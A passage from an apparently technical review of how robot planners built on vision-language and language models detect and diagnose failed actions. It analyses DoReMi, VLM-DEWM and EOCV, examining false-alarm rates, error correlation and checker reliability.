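| Collect food, with failed grasps and drops | 18% | 21% | 37% | 96% |

With obstacles in the way, even perfect information didn't help if it arrived after the walk. When carrying a box, the robot could still finish the task with late information, but it took longer. It averaged 61 seconds with perfect information after each skill, compared with 37 seconds with DoReMi and a fine-tuned VLM. In the food task, the problem was the VLM itself, which had to judge scenes with many objects.

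Guo and colleagues counted the VLM's errors in the food task and then trained it on 128 more images with matching text. They don't define "positive" in their table. If it means that the constraint holds, which seems likely because the positive counts are larger, the untrained VLM gave a false alarm on 27 of 105 satisfied constraints and missed 8 of 33 violations. After training, it gave 6 false alarms and missed one violation. Its balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on which answer counts as positive, rose from 0.75 to 0.96. Success in the last row of the table rose from 37% to 91%. The extra training images showed only fruit, but the improvement carried over to vegetables, seafood and new backgrounds.

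On a physical humanoid, the monitor ran once a second because the models were on remote computers. DoReMi with the untrained VLM succeeded in 20% of trials at both collecting food and stacking blocks. With the trained VLM, it succeeded in 90% and 80%, respectively, compared with 20% and 10% for Inner Monologue. The paper doesn't give the number of trials.

DoReMi's constant checking gave it a smaller advantage when Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with Inner Monologue on a similar simulated stacking task, with 60 runs per setting. With placements off by up to 3 cm, both systems succeeded in 40% of runs. At the highest rate of dropped blocks, DoReMi succeeded in 77% and Inner Monologue in 75%. They attribute this to DoReMi's frequent questions, which gave the VLM more chances to report a failure that hadn't happened. In one case, the VLM wrongly judged that a green block was no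 longer on top of a red one, so the robot repeated a step it had already completed.

In a simulated tea-pouring task, adding DoReMi reduced the robot controller's successes from 7 in 40 runs to none in 40, because the VLM couldn't determine the teapot's tilt from one image. Zhou and colleagues were comparing DoReMi with their own monitor, with which the controller succeeded in 16 of 40 runs, so they had less reason to tune DoReMi carefully. In their system, a VLM writes a short program for each step. The program tracks points on the objects and calculates, for example, whether a pan has tilted by more than 15 degrees, without querying the VLM again.

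### How false alarms add up

The earlier case of 50 checks, each with a 2% risk, follows a general rule. If each question has probability p of receiving a wrong answer that raises an alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k questions is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of a false alarm per question | 10 questions | 50 questions | 120 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
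| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 11% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 70% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99.8% |

A robot's task can easily require as many answers as the last column lists. In ViPlan, a benchmark that Merler and colleagues built to test checks like DKPrompt's, one attempt at a task can require up to 120. At 120 questions per run, the VLM could raise a false alarm on no more than about one question in 1,100 if at most 10% of good runs are to be interrupted.

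Independence means that a wrong answer to one question does not change the chance of a wrong answer to the next. This is rarely true when a VLM is given nearly the same image repeatedly. If poor lighting makes it misjudge whether the gripper is holding an apple, it will probably make the same mistake 0.2 seconds later. Errors then cluster in fewer runs, so the formula overstates the share of runs with a false alarm. If all the answers are right or wrong together, that share is p, however many questions there are. If nothing is assumed about how the errors are related, the share can be as high as k × p, capped at 100%.

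DoReMi's results suggest that its errors clustered or that its false alarms did little damage. With the trained VLM and no random drops, the food task took 27.6 seconds on average, enough for 138 checks of a constraint that applies throughout. At 6 false alarms per 105 satisfied constraints, more than 99.9% of runs would be interrupted if errors were independent. Yet the robot succeeded in 96% of runs and took no longer than with perfect information. One possible reason is that the language model can respond to a false alarm by choosing the same skill again, which causes only a short pause.

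Clustered errors are harder to fix by asking again because the VLM can repeat its mistake. If errors were independent, requiring two "no" answers in a row would cut a 5% false-alarm rate to 0.25% per pair of questions and add a 0.2-second delay. RoVLaP, a later system, replaces yes-or-no facts with probabilities so that one odd answer need not cause replanning.

Merler and colleagues found that repeated VLM errors can make a robot fail most of its tasks. They tested five open VLMs with a classical planner, checking preconditions and effects as DKPrompt does. Unlike in DKPrompt, the VLM also had to work out the starting state and could not answer "skip". In a simulated Blocksworld, the robot completed 46% of the tasks. No action failed in these runs, so it could have completed all of them if the VLM had answered correctly. In simulated homes, where many more predicates are hard to judge from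 one viewpoint, it completed only 5%. The same VLMs completed 34% of the household tasks when they chose the actions themselves and could replan after each one.

The difficulty remained with a newer VLM. In the household tasks, GPT-5.2 correctly judged whether the robot was holding an object 86 to 98% of the time, depending on task difficulty, but correctly judged whether a container was open only 53 to 59% of the time.

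If the VLM labeled a true precondition as false, the planner could run out of valid plans and stop. If it labeled a false one as true, the robot kept attempting an impossible action, such as opening a window that was already open. Merler and colleagues gave the VLM its earlier answers along with a note that something had gone wrong, but this didn't help much.

### Recover: rules for known failures

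Logical rules can replace the VLM's judgment if the robot already has a reliable description of the scene. *Recover* (Cornelio and Diab, 2024) uses an ontology, a formal catalogue of the objects, actions and possible failures in a simulated kitchen, with a rule for each type of failure. For example, if the robot was holding an object before an action other than picking up or putting down, and its gripper is empty afterwards, the robot has dropped the object. This rule would detect that the apple had slipped on the way to the fridge, but only once the robot arrived.

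The rules detected every failure in tests covering 12 tasks and 12 types of failure. A language model that judged each step from a description of the scene found the failure at the right step only about half the time. However, the simulator gave the rules the true identity and condition of every object and the source of every sound, so the tests left out most of the perception errors that affect DKPrompt and DoReMi. Each run also contained at most one failure, and Cornelio and Diab don't report a false-alarm rate.

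The perfect score also covers only failures for which the researchers had written a rule. When no rule applies, Recover treats the action as a success, so it misses any type of failure the researchers didn't foresee. DKPrompt and DoReMi check what should be true, so they don't need a list of what can go wrong. Whether the apple slipped or a child took it, a correct answer to "Is the robot holding the apple?" is enough to detect the failure.

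## VLM-DEWM: comparing a stated outcome with a stored record of the scene

If a camera shows an empty gripper, the robot may have put the part down, dropped it, or never picked it up. Telling these apart requires information about what the gripper was holding a moment ago. VLM-DEWM, a February 2026 system for factory robots, keeps this information in a state record, a description of the present scene that the system updates as the robot works. A VLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chooses each action and, in the same answer, gives the assumed state of the scene and the action's expected outcome. The system checks the assumed state against the record, runs the action, and compares the expected outcome with what the robot then observes.

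In DoReMi, a language model also writes the conditions, but a VLM judges each one from the current image. VLM-DEWM's record can also include objects outside the camera's current view, which matters in a factory with several workstations.

### What the record contains

| Part of the record | What it stores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Each object's shape and position, with the uncertainty | The gear is 40 cm from the shaft, give or take 1 cm |
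| Relations | Statements that link objects and areas | On(gear, table) |
| Task memory | The subtasks, their order and a log of past actions | "Pick up the gear" is done, and "insert the gear" is next |
| Interaction phase | What the robot is doing, and to which object | Holding(gear) |

The robot looks at the scene and updates the record before and after each skill, when it enters a new area, when the VLM asks for an update, and when its force sensors or motion tracking detect something unexpected. It also does so if 10 seconds pass without any of these. Between updates, the recorded positions of objects stay the same. If an object goes unseen, this only adds uncertainty to its position, with a standard deviation of about 3 cm in each direction after one update cycle and 10 cm after ten.

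The VLM proposes the relations, and the system tests them against the geometry before accepting them. To test whether two parts are touching, it divides the squared distance between their estimated positions by the sum of their variances, and accepts the relation if the result is at most 7.8. If the two positions are 12 cm apart along one axis, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the result is 144/(1 + 1) = 72, and the system rejects the contact. If one part then goes unseen for two cycles, its variance grows by 20 cm², the result falls to 144/22 = 6.5, and the system accepts the same contact. The test therefore becomes easier to pass as the robot becomes less certain where a part is. Passing it shows only that the estimated positions don't rule out the relation, although the paper describes the threshold as giving 95% confidence that the relation holds.

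The record is also slow to reflect that an object is missing. Each time the robot scans an area and doesn't find an object it expected there, it multiplies its confidence in that object by 0.95. After ten such scans in a row, confidence drops below 0.6 and the planner adds a step to verify the object. This delay prevents false alarms when a person's arm briefly blocks the view, but the record can still list a removed part as present for nine scans. To limit the resulting errors, the robot always looks at an object again before handling it.

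### Declared and simulated outcomes

For each step, the VLM fills in a form with the action, a belief about the scene, the expected outcome, a confidence level and a fallback. If the robot is about to pick up a gear, the belief might be On(gear, table) and the expected outcome Holding(gear). These are a precondition and an effect, as in STRIPS, but the VLM writes new ones for every action, so engineers don't have to list them.

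Before the robot moves, the system checks that the form is complete, that every object it names is in the record, and that the stated belief fits the geometry. For On(gear, table), the middle of the gear must lie above the table, with almost no gap between them. If a check fails, the VLM has to try again, up to a fixed number of times. These checks can catch an invented object or a wrong location for a real one, but not a precondition that the VLM omitted.

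The VLM declares the expected outcome. It writes Holding(gear) because picking something up normally ends with holding it, and no part of the system calculates whether this gripper will keep hold of this gear at this speed. DEWM stands for Dynamic External World Model, where "dynamic" means that the record changes when the scene does. It contains no model of motion or forces that could predict the next scene. The developers acknowledge that their checks cover geometry but not dynamics, such as whether a load stays stable while the arm accelerates, and they hope to add a physics simulator. EMPIRIC and SIMMER already predict outcomes by simulation.

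The outcome a VLM declares can be impossible or incomplete. If the VLM declares that a ball will rest on a sloping lid, the system may detect the error only when the ball rolls off, whereas a simulation could have rejected the step beforehand. If the VLM declares only that a tray of bolts will be on the bench, the check after the action will miss a bolt that falls off on the way.

### When the gear slips

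In VLM-DEWM's main example, a robot arm has to carry a gear to a shaft and fit it on. On the way, the gear slips out of the gripper and lands on the table. The expected phase is Holding(gear), but the observed phase is Idle.

The system treats a grasp as failed if the gripper measures less than 5 newtons just after closing, but this gear slipped after that check. While the arm is carrying something, the only force threshold the developers list is an outside force above 15 newtons, which indicates a collision, and a falling gear might not produce that much force. The gripper's fingers would also close further once the gear was gone. The developers logged the gripper's width to establish the true cause of each failure afterwards, but they don't list it among the live triggers. Detecting a slip during carrying therefore seems to depend mostly on vision, which can show that the gear is no longer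 moving with the gripper. The developers don't report the detection delay.

The system commits an action's outcome to the record only if the robot's controller confirms through force feedback that the action ran, and a new look at the scene confirms the stated change. After a pick, the object has to move with the gripper. After a placement, it has to lie still in the right spot, and after an insertion, the two parts have to fit together as expected. If either check fails, the system rolls the update back, so the record never lists the gear as fitted to the shaft. The robot still has to find the gear, which is on the table.

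After a failed check, a set of fixed rules works out how the observed scene differs from the expected one. The developers call this the discrepancy operator. Its result has three components:

Δ = (Δ phase, Δ relations, Δ geometry).

The first component compares the two phases and is empty if they match. The second lists the expected relations that are missing and the observed relations that nobody expected. The third is the distance between an object's expected and observed positions, which the system flags if it is more than 5 cm. If the gear comes to rest 30 cm from the gripper, the comparison looks like this:

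| Component | Expected | Observed | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase | Holding(gear) | Idle | Holding(gear) became Idle |
| Relations | The gear is not on any surface | On(gear, table) | Unexpected: On(gear, table) |
| Geometry | The gear is in the gripper | The gear is 30 cm away | 30 cm, over the 5 cm limit |

The middle row works only if the expected relations are the old ones with the VLM's declared changes applied. Otherwise, every relation the action didn't change would count as unexpected. VLM-DEWM defines the declared changes but doesn't explicitly describe this step.

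Comparing all the relations in a scene turns up irrelevant differences, as it did with Shakey, but they do less harm here because the system makes the full comparison only after the narrower check has failed. A spoon that someone has moved can clutter the report but can't trigger an alarm. However, a change that matters will also trigger an alarm only if it affects the declared outcome, trips a force threshold, or contradicts a belief that the VLM outputs before a later action.

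Four more rules turn the change of phase into a likely cause:

| Expected phase | Observed phase | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Holding(X) | Idle | The object slipped, or the gripper failed |
| Holding(X) | Holding(Y) | The robot mistook one object for another |
| Approaching(X) | Idle | Something interrupted the motion, such as a collision |
| Placing(X, Y) | Holding(X) | The object would not go into place |

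The system writes a plain-language report of the discrepancies and their likely cause. The VLM receives this report with the failed action, the log of recent actions and the current scene, and writes a new list of subtasks. After the slip, the new list can begin with finding the gear and picking it up from the table. Without the report, the robot might move its empty gripper to the shaft again.

### Sixty trials on a real arm

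The developers tested VLM-DEWM on a physical Franka arm that picked up and assembled parts. They ran 60 trials and caused a failure in 20 by making the part slip, putting an obstacle in the way or moving the target. A trial succeeded if the finished assembly was within 5 mm and 2 degrees of the design. VLM-DEWM succeeded in 95% of trials, while the three alternatives, which used the same VLM alone or with a different kind of memory, succeeded in none.

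It is unclear which trials the 95% covers. The results table lists 60 trials, which would mean 57 successes. But the abstract calls the figure a recovery rate, which suggests it covers only the 20 trials with induced failures, and so 19 successes. The diagnosis results fit the first reading better. The system found the right cause immediately in 6 of the 20 failures and after several rounds in another 11, which leaves 3. If those 3 trials failed and all the others succeeded, the total is 57 of 60, or 95%, and the robot recovered from 17 of the 20 failures, or 85%.

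The 0% scores are also hard to interpret. If they cover all 60 trials, the alternatives failed even when nobody interfered, so recovery wasn't their only problem. If they cover only the 20 disturbed trials, they measure recovery, but the sample is small.

The two memory systems were not built for robots either. *SAGE* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes three cooperating language-model agents, tested on text games, web tasks, coding and questions about long documents. *GEAR* (Shen, Diao and colleagues, 2025) retrieves documents for questions that need several pieces of evidence. *VLM-DEWM* adapts both to the arm. In that version, GEAR's memory couldn't record that an object had moved, so it was likely to fail once a part was on the table. *VLM-DEWM* doesn't test a system like DKPrompt, which would have checked the gripper after each action and replanned.

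The developers learned more by removing parts of their own system. They ran 20 trials of each version on the real arm:

| Part removed | Success | Calls to the VLM per trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 54 |
| Geometry | 0% | – |
| Relations | 0% | – |
| Task memory | 90% | 266 |
| Interaction phase | 55% | – |

We can learn little about monitoring from the two zeros. Without the relations, for example, the VLM couldn't connect its instructions to objects in the scene, so the robot failed at the first step. The last row is more useful because the robot could still plan and act without the interaction phase. It could tell that a task had failed but not at what point, so it repeated the same action. In those 20 trials, the developers counted six slips and three perception errors, and nine trials failed. If each incident happened in a different trial, the robot recovered from none of them.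 The complete system succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 11 of 20 without the interaction phase. That difference is unlikely to be luck, but the developers don't say how many incidents occurred in the complete system's trials.

The simulated tests were longer, but perception was easier because the simulator gave the system every object's true outline and position. In an assembly task, VLM-DEWM succeeded in 94% of 50 trials, compared with 72% for SAGE and 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Gemini had to write the whole plan in one call, so part of VLM-DEWM's lead over it comes from receiving any feedback. In a second test, a robot explored a simulated town, and the record was correct for 93% of the objects that were out of view, compared with 56% for SAGE's memory. These results show that the record can preserve accurate information, but not how well it handles inaccurate information.

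The developers describe how bad information can cause errors. If the vision software merges two red cubes into one, the record lists a single object and the system has no way to correct it. If a banana turns up on the assembly table, the system may match it to a known yellow cylinder and try to force it into place. As with the tomato mistaken for an apple, the belief and the record can then agree even though both are wrong. The trials on the real arm mostly avoided this problem because the robot had computer models of all the parts and a filter removed doubtful detections.

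The developers had planned for all three kinds of induced failure. A slip and a blocked motion each have a row in the table of likely causes, and a moved target can be detected from the geometry. The trials don't include any other kind of failure, such as a gear with a broken tooth.

VLM-DEWM reports neither a false-alarm rate nor a missed-fault rate. The 40 undisturbed trials would have been a good place to count false alarms. The success rate doesn't show how many occurred, because a robot can finish the task despite false alarms, as DoReMi's results suggest.

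### Knowing that something failed, and knowing why

Detection means deciding whether something has gone wrong, and diagnosis means working out what. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), a study of fault monitoring, expresses the difference mathematically by listing every possible fault with a 1 if it is present and a 0 if it isn't. Detection only requires deciding whether the list contains a 1, while diagnosis requires getting every entry right. With four possible faults that can occur together, there are 15 combinations in which something is wrong, and a detector doesn't need to tell them apart.

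VLM-DEWM's diagnoses were right in 36.96% of attempts on the real arm, which matches 17 correct diagnoses in 46 attempts. The system eventually found the cause of 17 in 20 failures. The table of tests with parts removed gives 68.97% for the complete system, which would match 20 correct diagnoses in 29 attempts. The two figures may come from separate sets of trials, but the developers don't explain the difference. It is also unclear which component's diagnoses they counted, because they describe diagnosis as the job of the fixed rules but also instruct the VLM to give the root cause.

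Gemini 2.5 Pro shows a similar gap between detection and diagnosis on recordings of a real two-armed robot. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, tested it on 500 recordings. People operated the robot remotely in most of the team's recordings, and a learned policy controlled it in the rest, so no language-model planner was involved. Gemini correctly judged whether the task had succeeded 93% of the time. It chose the right type of failure from four options only 41% of the time, and identified the subtask where the trouble began 33% of the time.

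The published percentages imply that about 445 of the 500 recordings show failures, so a model that always answered "failed" would score about 89%, only four points below the reported 93%. We can't calculate the balanced accuracy because the researchers don't give separate scores for successes and failures.

Training greatly improved diagnosis. Zeng and colleagues trained a much smaller VLM on 4,702 other recordings, and it identified the type of failure in 91% of cases and the subtask in 93%. At least 17 of the 22 test tasks also appeared in the training data, so these scores mostly reflect performance on familiar tasks.

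Some causes of failure can't be identified from a robot's sensor readings. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, simulated a robot that turns a key with one hand while it pushes a door with the other. A scripted controller ran the robot, and no language model planned the task. If one hand acts too late, the door stays shut. It stays shut in the same way if the push was also too weak, because the force needed is hidden and varies between attempts. When the hand with the key was late, no sensor reading could show better than guessing whether the push had also been too weak.

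The robot could still recover by trying different repairs. The researchers replayed 386 failed attempts and allowed two repairs for each. A robot that settled on one cause, either bad timing or a weak push, opened the door in 211 cases. A second robot checked only whether the hands had acted at the same time, made the matching correction and, if that failed, corrected both the timing and the push. It opened the door in 297 cases, as many as a robot told the true cause. Knowing the cause mainly saved time: that robot opened the door with its first repair in 289 cases, compared to 200 for the second robot. Correcting both the timing and the push straight away, with no diagnosis, also opened the door in 297 cases, but it meant pushing harder every time, which could damage a real door.

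VLM-DEWM's slip rule has a similar limitation because the mismatch, "expected Holding, observed Idle", is the same whether the gear was oily or the grip was too weak. The developers note that grasping again may fail if the robot doesn't change its grip force. The 11 failures that took several rounds to diagnose suggest that the robot also made up for wrong first guesses by trying again.

Bonin and colleagues also found that a VLM can diagnose failures better after seeing a successful attempt. They gave a VLM two images from each failed attempt and asked, in three wordings, whether a particular hand had acted too late. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the hand with the key, the scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.98 depending on the wording, with a median of 0.50. When they first showed the VLM a successful attempt on the same door, the median rose to 0.97.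 For the pushing hand, the median rose from 0.60 to 0.79.

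## EOCV: expectations written by the planner itself

VLM-DEWM calls its VLM dozens of times per trial, and every call adds cost and delay. A planner can make fewer calls by writing several actions at once, but then it writes the later ones without seeing the results of the earlier ones. *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a compromise called expectation-observation consistency verification (EOCV). A language model writes up to five actions in one call and adds a sentence to each saying what the robot should observe next. The robot works through the batch as long as its observations match these sentences. At the first mismatch, it discards the remaining actions and calls the model again. EOCV was tested in two text worlds and a simulated home, not on a physical robot.

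### Turning a sentence into a test

Earlier systems also had language models write expectations. *PreAct* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) asked a model to predict each observation and then reflect on how the real one differed. With GPT-4, this raised success on household tasks in a text world from 68% to 78%. The model still wrote one action at a time, and no separate check triggered replanning. *Enhancing Robustness in Language-Driven Robotics* (Garrabé, Teixeira and colleagues, 2024) had a small language model write the expected outcome of each plan step. These outcomes helped the model that wrote the robot's code, but the system detected failed steps with a few hand-written rules.

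EOCV uses the expectation itself as the test. For action j in a batch, the expectation is

ôⱼ₊₁ = π(q, oₜ, cⱼ, aⱼ),

where π is the language model, q is the task, oₜ is the last real observation, cⱼ is the history plus the actions already in the batch, and aⱼ is the action. The last real observation dates from before the batch, so the expectation for the fourth action assumes that the first three worked. After the action, the system compares the new observation with the expectation and calculates a consistency score:

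vⱼ₊₁ = V(oⱼ₊₁, ôⱼ₊₁).

In the text worlds, both are sentences. An embedding model turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

V(o, ô) = e(o) · e(ô) / (‖e(o)‖ ‖e(ô)‖),

where e(o) is the vector for sentence o. Identical sentences score 1, and the batch continues if the score is above 0.6. In the simulated home, the observation is an image, so the system asks a VLM whether the image fits the sentence. The same VLM also writes the plan.

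One of Zhu and colleagues' examples comes from ScienceWorld, a text world of school science experiments. The model plans to heat a glass cup in an oven but has left out the step of opening the door.

| Action in the batch | Expected observation | Actual observation |
|---|---|---|
| Move the cup to the oven | "You move the glass cup to the oven." | An error message, because the oven is closed |
| Close the oven | "The oven is now closed." | Action discarded |
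| Turn on the oven | "The oven is now activated." | Action discarded |
| Wait | "You decide to wait for 10 iterations." | Action discarded |

After the mismatch, the model opened the oven and tried again. Without checks, the same model made the same failed move, then turned on the empty oven, waited and looked at it. The oven turned on as intended, so checking that action alone would not have revealed a problem.

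The cosine check benefits from the fixed wording of text worlds. In ALFWorld, a text world of household tasks, the prompt shows the model what the game prints after a successful pickup. The model can therefore predict the sentence almost word for word, and a failure message looks quite different. With freer descriptions, the check might confuse a statement with its opposite. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared sentences with their plain negations, such as "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", using eight recent embedding models, and found similarity scores between 0.6 and 1. If EOCV's embedding model behaves the same way, "The oven is open" would pass as a match for "The oven is not open".

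### Actions without an expectation

Some observations can't be predicted. When a robot opens a drawer to find out what is inside, a specific expectation would be a guess. EOCV therefore writes no expectation for information-seeking actions and doesn't check them. These include going somewhere and opening a container in ALFWorld, and all navigation in the simulated home. After such an action, the robot may continue looking around, but the system discards any later action in the batch that would change the world, because the model wrote it without the new information.

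This rule lets the robot search with fewer model calls and fewer tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. In one ALFWorld task, the robot went to a drawer, opened it, went to the next drawer and found a watch there in one call, then picked up the watch in a second. A planner that wrote one action per call needed five calls and 78% more tokens. The disadvantage is that the robot doesn't stop when it finds something early. If the watch had been in the first drawer, the robot would still have opened the second.

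Skipping checks also leaves gaps in the monitoring. No check covers our robot's walk to the fridge, so it could drop the apple on the way without the loss being detected. The model receives a new observation before it writes "put the apple in", but in ALFWorld that observation describes the fridge, not the gripper. The robot might discover the loss only when it tries to put the apple in. Such gaps are common, since EOCV skipped checks for 76 to 80% of actions in ALFWorld, 46 to 56% in ScienceWorld and 58 to 60% in the simulated home.

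In the main experiments, the researchers listed the information-seeking actions in advance. In ALFWorld, they also had the model label these actions itself, and its labels matched the list more than 99% of the time. With its own labels, the model completed 126 of 134 tasks, compared to 127 with the list, and used 8% fewer tokens.

### What the checks cost and save

The main comparison is among three planners: EOCV, one that writes a single action per call, and one that writes batches of actions without checks. ALFWorld has 134 tasks, and its reward is the percentage of tasks completed. ScienceWorld, with 271 tasks, and EB-Habitat, a simulated home with 300 tasks, both give partial credit. The table shows average rewards out of 100 and the token savings relative to writing one action per call. The averages cover three models in each of the text worlds, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and two models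 in EB-Habitat.

| | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | EB-Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action per call | 88.81 | 89.37 | 66.94 |
| Batches without checks | 83.58 (43% saved) | 82.56 (59% saved) | 56.56 (62% saved) |
| EOCV | 88.56 (35% saved) | 88.87 (31% saved) | 67.77 (29% saved) |

EOCV recovered almost all of the reward that unchecked batches lost, and in two of the three settings it kept about half or more of their savings. It did not make the robot more successful than planning one action per call did. Across 28 pairs of runs, some with extra planning methods, the average difference was 0.05 points (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.43). Many of the pairs share models and tasks, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

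The token counts weight input less than output, as providers' prices do. For Qwen3.5-9B, an input token counts one-eighth as much as an output token. On ALFWorld, one action per call used 6.15 million input tokens and 1.95 million output tokens, or 6.15/8 + 1.95 = 2.72 million weighted tokens. EOCV used 5.36/8 + 0.93 = 1.60 million. Most of the saving came from reduced reasoning, the text the model generates before it answers, because the model reasons only once per batch. DeepSeek-V3.2 ran with reasoning turned off, and its output more than doubled under EOCV because of the expectations and discarded actions. EOCV still saved 35% because the model processed the instructions and history less often.

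Checking adds little computation in the text worlds because the embedding model is small. Replacing it with a language model raised total token use by 6% in ALFWorld and 15% in ScienceWorld, with almost the same accuracy. In the home, the 29% saving already accounts for the VLM's checks.

Further tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 on ALFWorld show which parts of EOCV matter for success and which for cost:

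| Version | Tasks completed (of 134) | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One action per call | 127 | 3.79 million |
| Batches without checks | 121 | 1.73 million |
| EOCV | 127 | 2.45 million |
| EOCV with an expectation for every action | 127 | 3.96 million |
| No expectations, but a new call after each action that changes the world | 127 | 3.23 million |

The last version called the model again after every action that could go wrong, and it matched EOCV's success without comparing anything. So in this test, the expectations made the planner cheaper but not more reliable. They saved money only when combined with skipping, because EOCV with an expectation for every action cost more than writing one action per call.

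A simpler monitor could replan only when an action produces a failure message. This would be enough for the closed oven, where the game prints an error. Checking an expectation can in principle also catch actions that run normally but have the wrong result. Zhu and colleagues tried the simpler monitor with one model in each text world. EOCV scored 3.73 points higher on ALFWorld and 5.21 points higher on ScienceWorld, but used more tokens. The ALFWorld difference is five tasks out of 134, which could be luck. Some of the gain may also come from EOCV's rule of calling the model again after a look around, which the researchers don't describe as part of the simpler monitor.

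### How often the checker was wrong

Two graduate students labeled 300 pairs of expectations and observations from each setting as matching or not. The embedding check agreed with every label in ALFWorld. On images from the simulated home, the VLM Qwen3.6-Flash had a precision of 89.38% and a recall of 87.07%. Precision is the share of "positive" answers that are right, and recall is the share of actual positives that the checker finds. Zhu and colleagues don't say whether "positive" means a match or a mismatch, so we can't tell which figure reflects false alarms and which reflects missed faults.

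The numbers in the appendix show that "positive" means a mismatch. The appendix divides the same 300 pairs by whether the robot's action failed, and reports that the VLM correctly judged 202 of 232 failed actions and 44 of 68 successful ones. If a mismatch is positive, recall is 202/232, or 87.07%, and precision is 202/(202 + 24), or 89.38%, because the VLM wrongly reported a mismatch for 24 successful actions. Both match the reported figures exactly. If a match were positive, recall would be 44/68, or 65%.

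| | VLM reports a mismatch | VLM reports a match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch (the action failed) | 202 | 30 missed faults | 232 |
| Match (the action succeeded) | 24 false alarms | 44 | 68 |

The VLM missed 13% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 35% of the successful actions. Precision was 89.38% despite this high false-alarm rate because most of the actions in the sample had failed. Balanced accuracy was (0.871 + 0.647)/2 = 0.76. The VLM classified 82% of the pairs correctly, only slightly more than the 77% it would have got by always reporting a mismatch.

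In ScienceWorld, the embedding check had 100% recall and 96.46% precision. If "positive" means the same thing there, these figures are consistent with 109 correct alarms, 4 false alarms and no missed faults, which is a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

Despite its false alarms, EOCV scored as well as a planner that writes one action per call in the simulated home. A false alarm there only makes the model look at the newest image and plan again, which the one-action planner does after every action. If the checker always raised an alarm, EOCV would behave much like that planner, which scored 66.94, and would no longer save tokens. With no alarms at all, it would behave more like unchecked batches, which scored 56.56. The reward is therefore a poor measure of false alarms, which mainly increase token use. They would matter more on a robot that had to stop, back away or fetch the object again after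 each one.

### Why most image checks found a mismatch

Observations matched expectations in 66.78% of the checked steps in the text worlds, but in only 28.55% in the simulated home. The VLM's errors don't explain the low rate in the home. In the labeled sample of 300 pairs, the students found a match in 68 (23%) and the VLM in 74 (25%). The VLM's false alarms and missed faults nearly canceled out, so a perfect checker would have found slightly fewer matches. The cosine threshold doesn't explain the low rate either, because the image check doesn't use it.

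The main cause is that most of the checked actions failed, often because the robot was searching. *EmbodiedBench* (2025), the benchmark that includes EB-Habitat, lets the robot navigate only to furniture and other places that hold objects, so it may have to visit several to find its target. Zhu and colleagues prompt the robot to try a pickup at each place even if it can't see the object, so failed pickups are a normal part of the search.

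The expectations don't allow for the possibility that an object is absent. In one example, the VLM planned to pick up a pear and wrote that the robot "picks up a pear from the left counter", but there was no pear in the scene. The sentence describes success rather than the likely outcome. The resulting alarm was a correct signal to look elsewhere, though nothing had gone wrong with the robot. If EOCV treated such attempts as ways of gathering information, it would have fewer mismatches even with the same checker.

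The text average also combines two very different results. Depending on the model, observations matched expectations in 66 to 82% of checked steps in ScienceWorld but in only 44 to 47% in ALFWorld. The checker made no errors on the labeled ALFWorld pairs, so more than half of the checked actions there really did turn out differently from what the model had written. Zhu and colleagues don't break down the reasons. When they varied the threshold in ALFWorld, the reward hardly changed over a wide range. Token use rose slightly at both ends, because a low threshold let mistakes through and a high one caused needless replanning.

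Failures in the simulated home are also easier to see than many real ones. According to *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks* (2023), which introduced the tasks behind EB-Habitat, the simulator carries out an action only if it is valid. An impossible grasp leaves the scene unchanged, and the robot never drops an apple on the way to the fridge. Even under these conditions, the VLM missed 13% of failures. In EmbodiedBench, the simulator also reports in text whether each action was valid, and that report alone would have sorted all 300 pairs in the labeled sample correctly. A physical robot would not have this report, so it would have to rely on the images or other sensors.

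### When every expectation comes true

A matching observation shows that an action did what the model predicted, but not that the action was the right one. One EmbodiedBench instruction asks for "a small red object with green top". Suppose the user means a strawberry and the model chooses an apple. The robot picks up the apple, carries it and puts it down, and every observation matches the model's prediction. This is a planning failure, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that EOCV doesn't address such failures. They also note that EOCV checks only after the action, which is too late if the action can't be undone.

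In the simulated home, the same model plans and checks, so it can make the same mistake twice, as in the earlier example of a tomato mistaken for an apple. The published tests can't measure this because the simulated robot picks up objects by name, so it never grasps a tomato when the plan specifies an apple.

Checking can lose much of its benefit when the planner and the checker tend to make the same errors. Suppose the planner misidentifies an object in 5% of tasks. If the checker's errors are independent of the planner's and it misses 10% of these mistakes, 0.5% of tasks contain an undetected mistake. If the checker shares the planner's errors and misses 70% of them, that rises to 3.5%.

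A miss rate that high occurs in at least one field. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six VLMs answer questions about medical images and then check the answers. The VLMs accepted 71% of wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a model that accepted half of another model's wrong answers would accept 70 to 90% of its own. Hiding the first answer didn't solve the problem, because a VLM that answered again repeated its error, or made a compatible one, in 79% of cases. Medical images are harder than most kitchen scenes, and the VLMs were small, so the 71% may not apply to household robots.

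Using a different model as the checker helps less than we might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 model configurations as checkers on about 1,300 recordings of AI agents using websites and computer programs. The checkers approved 80 to 96% of the successful runs but detected only 34 to 78% of the failed ones. Most of the checkers came from different model families than the agents, so a bias toward their own work can't fully explain the missed failures.

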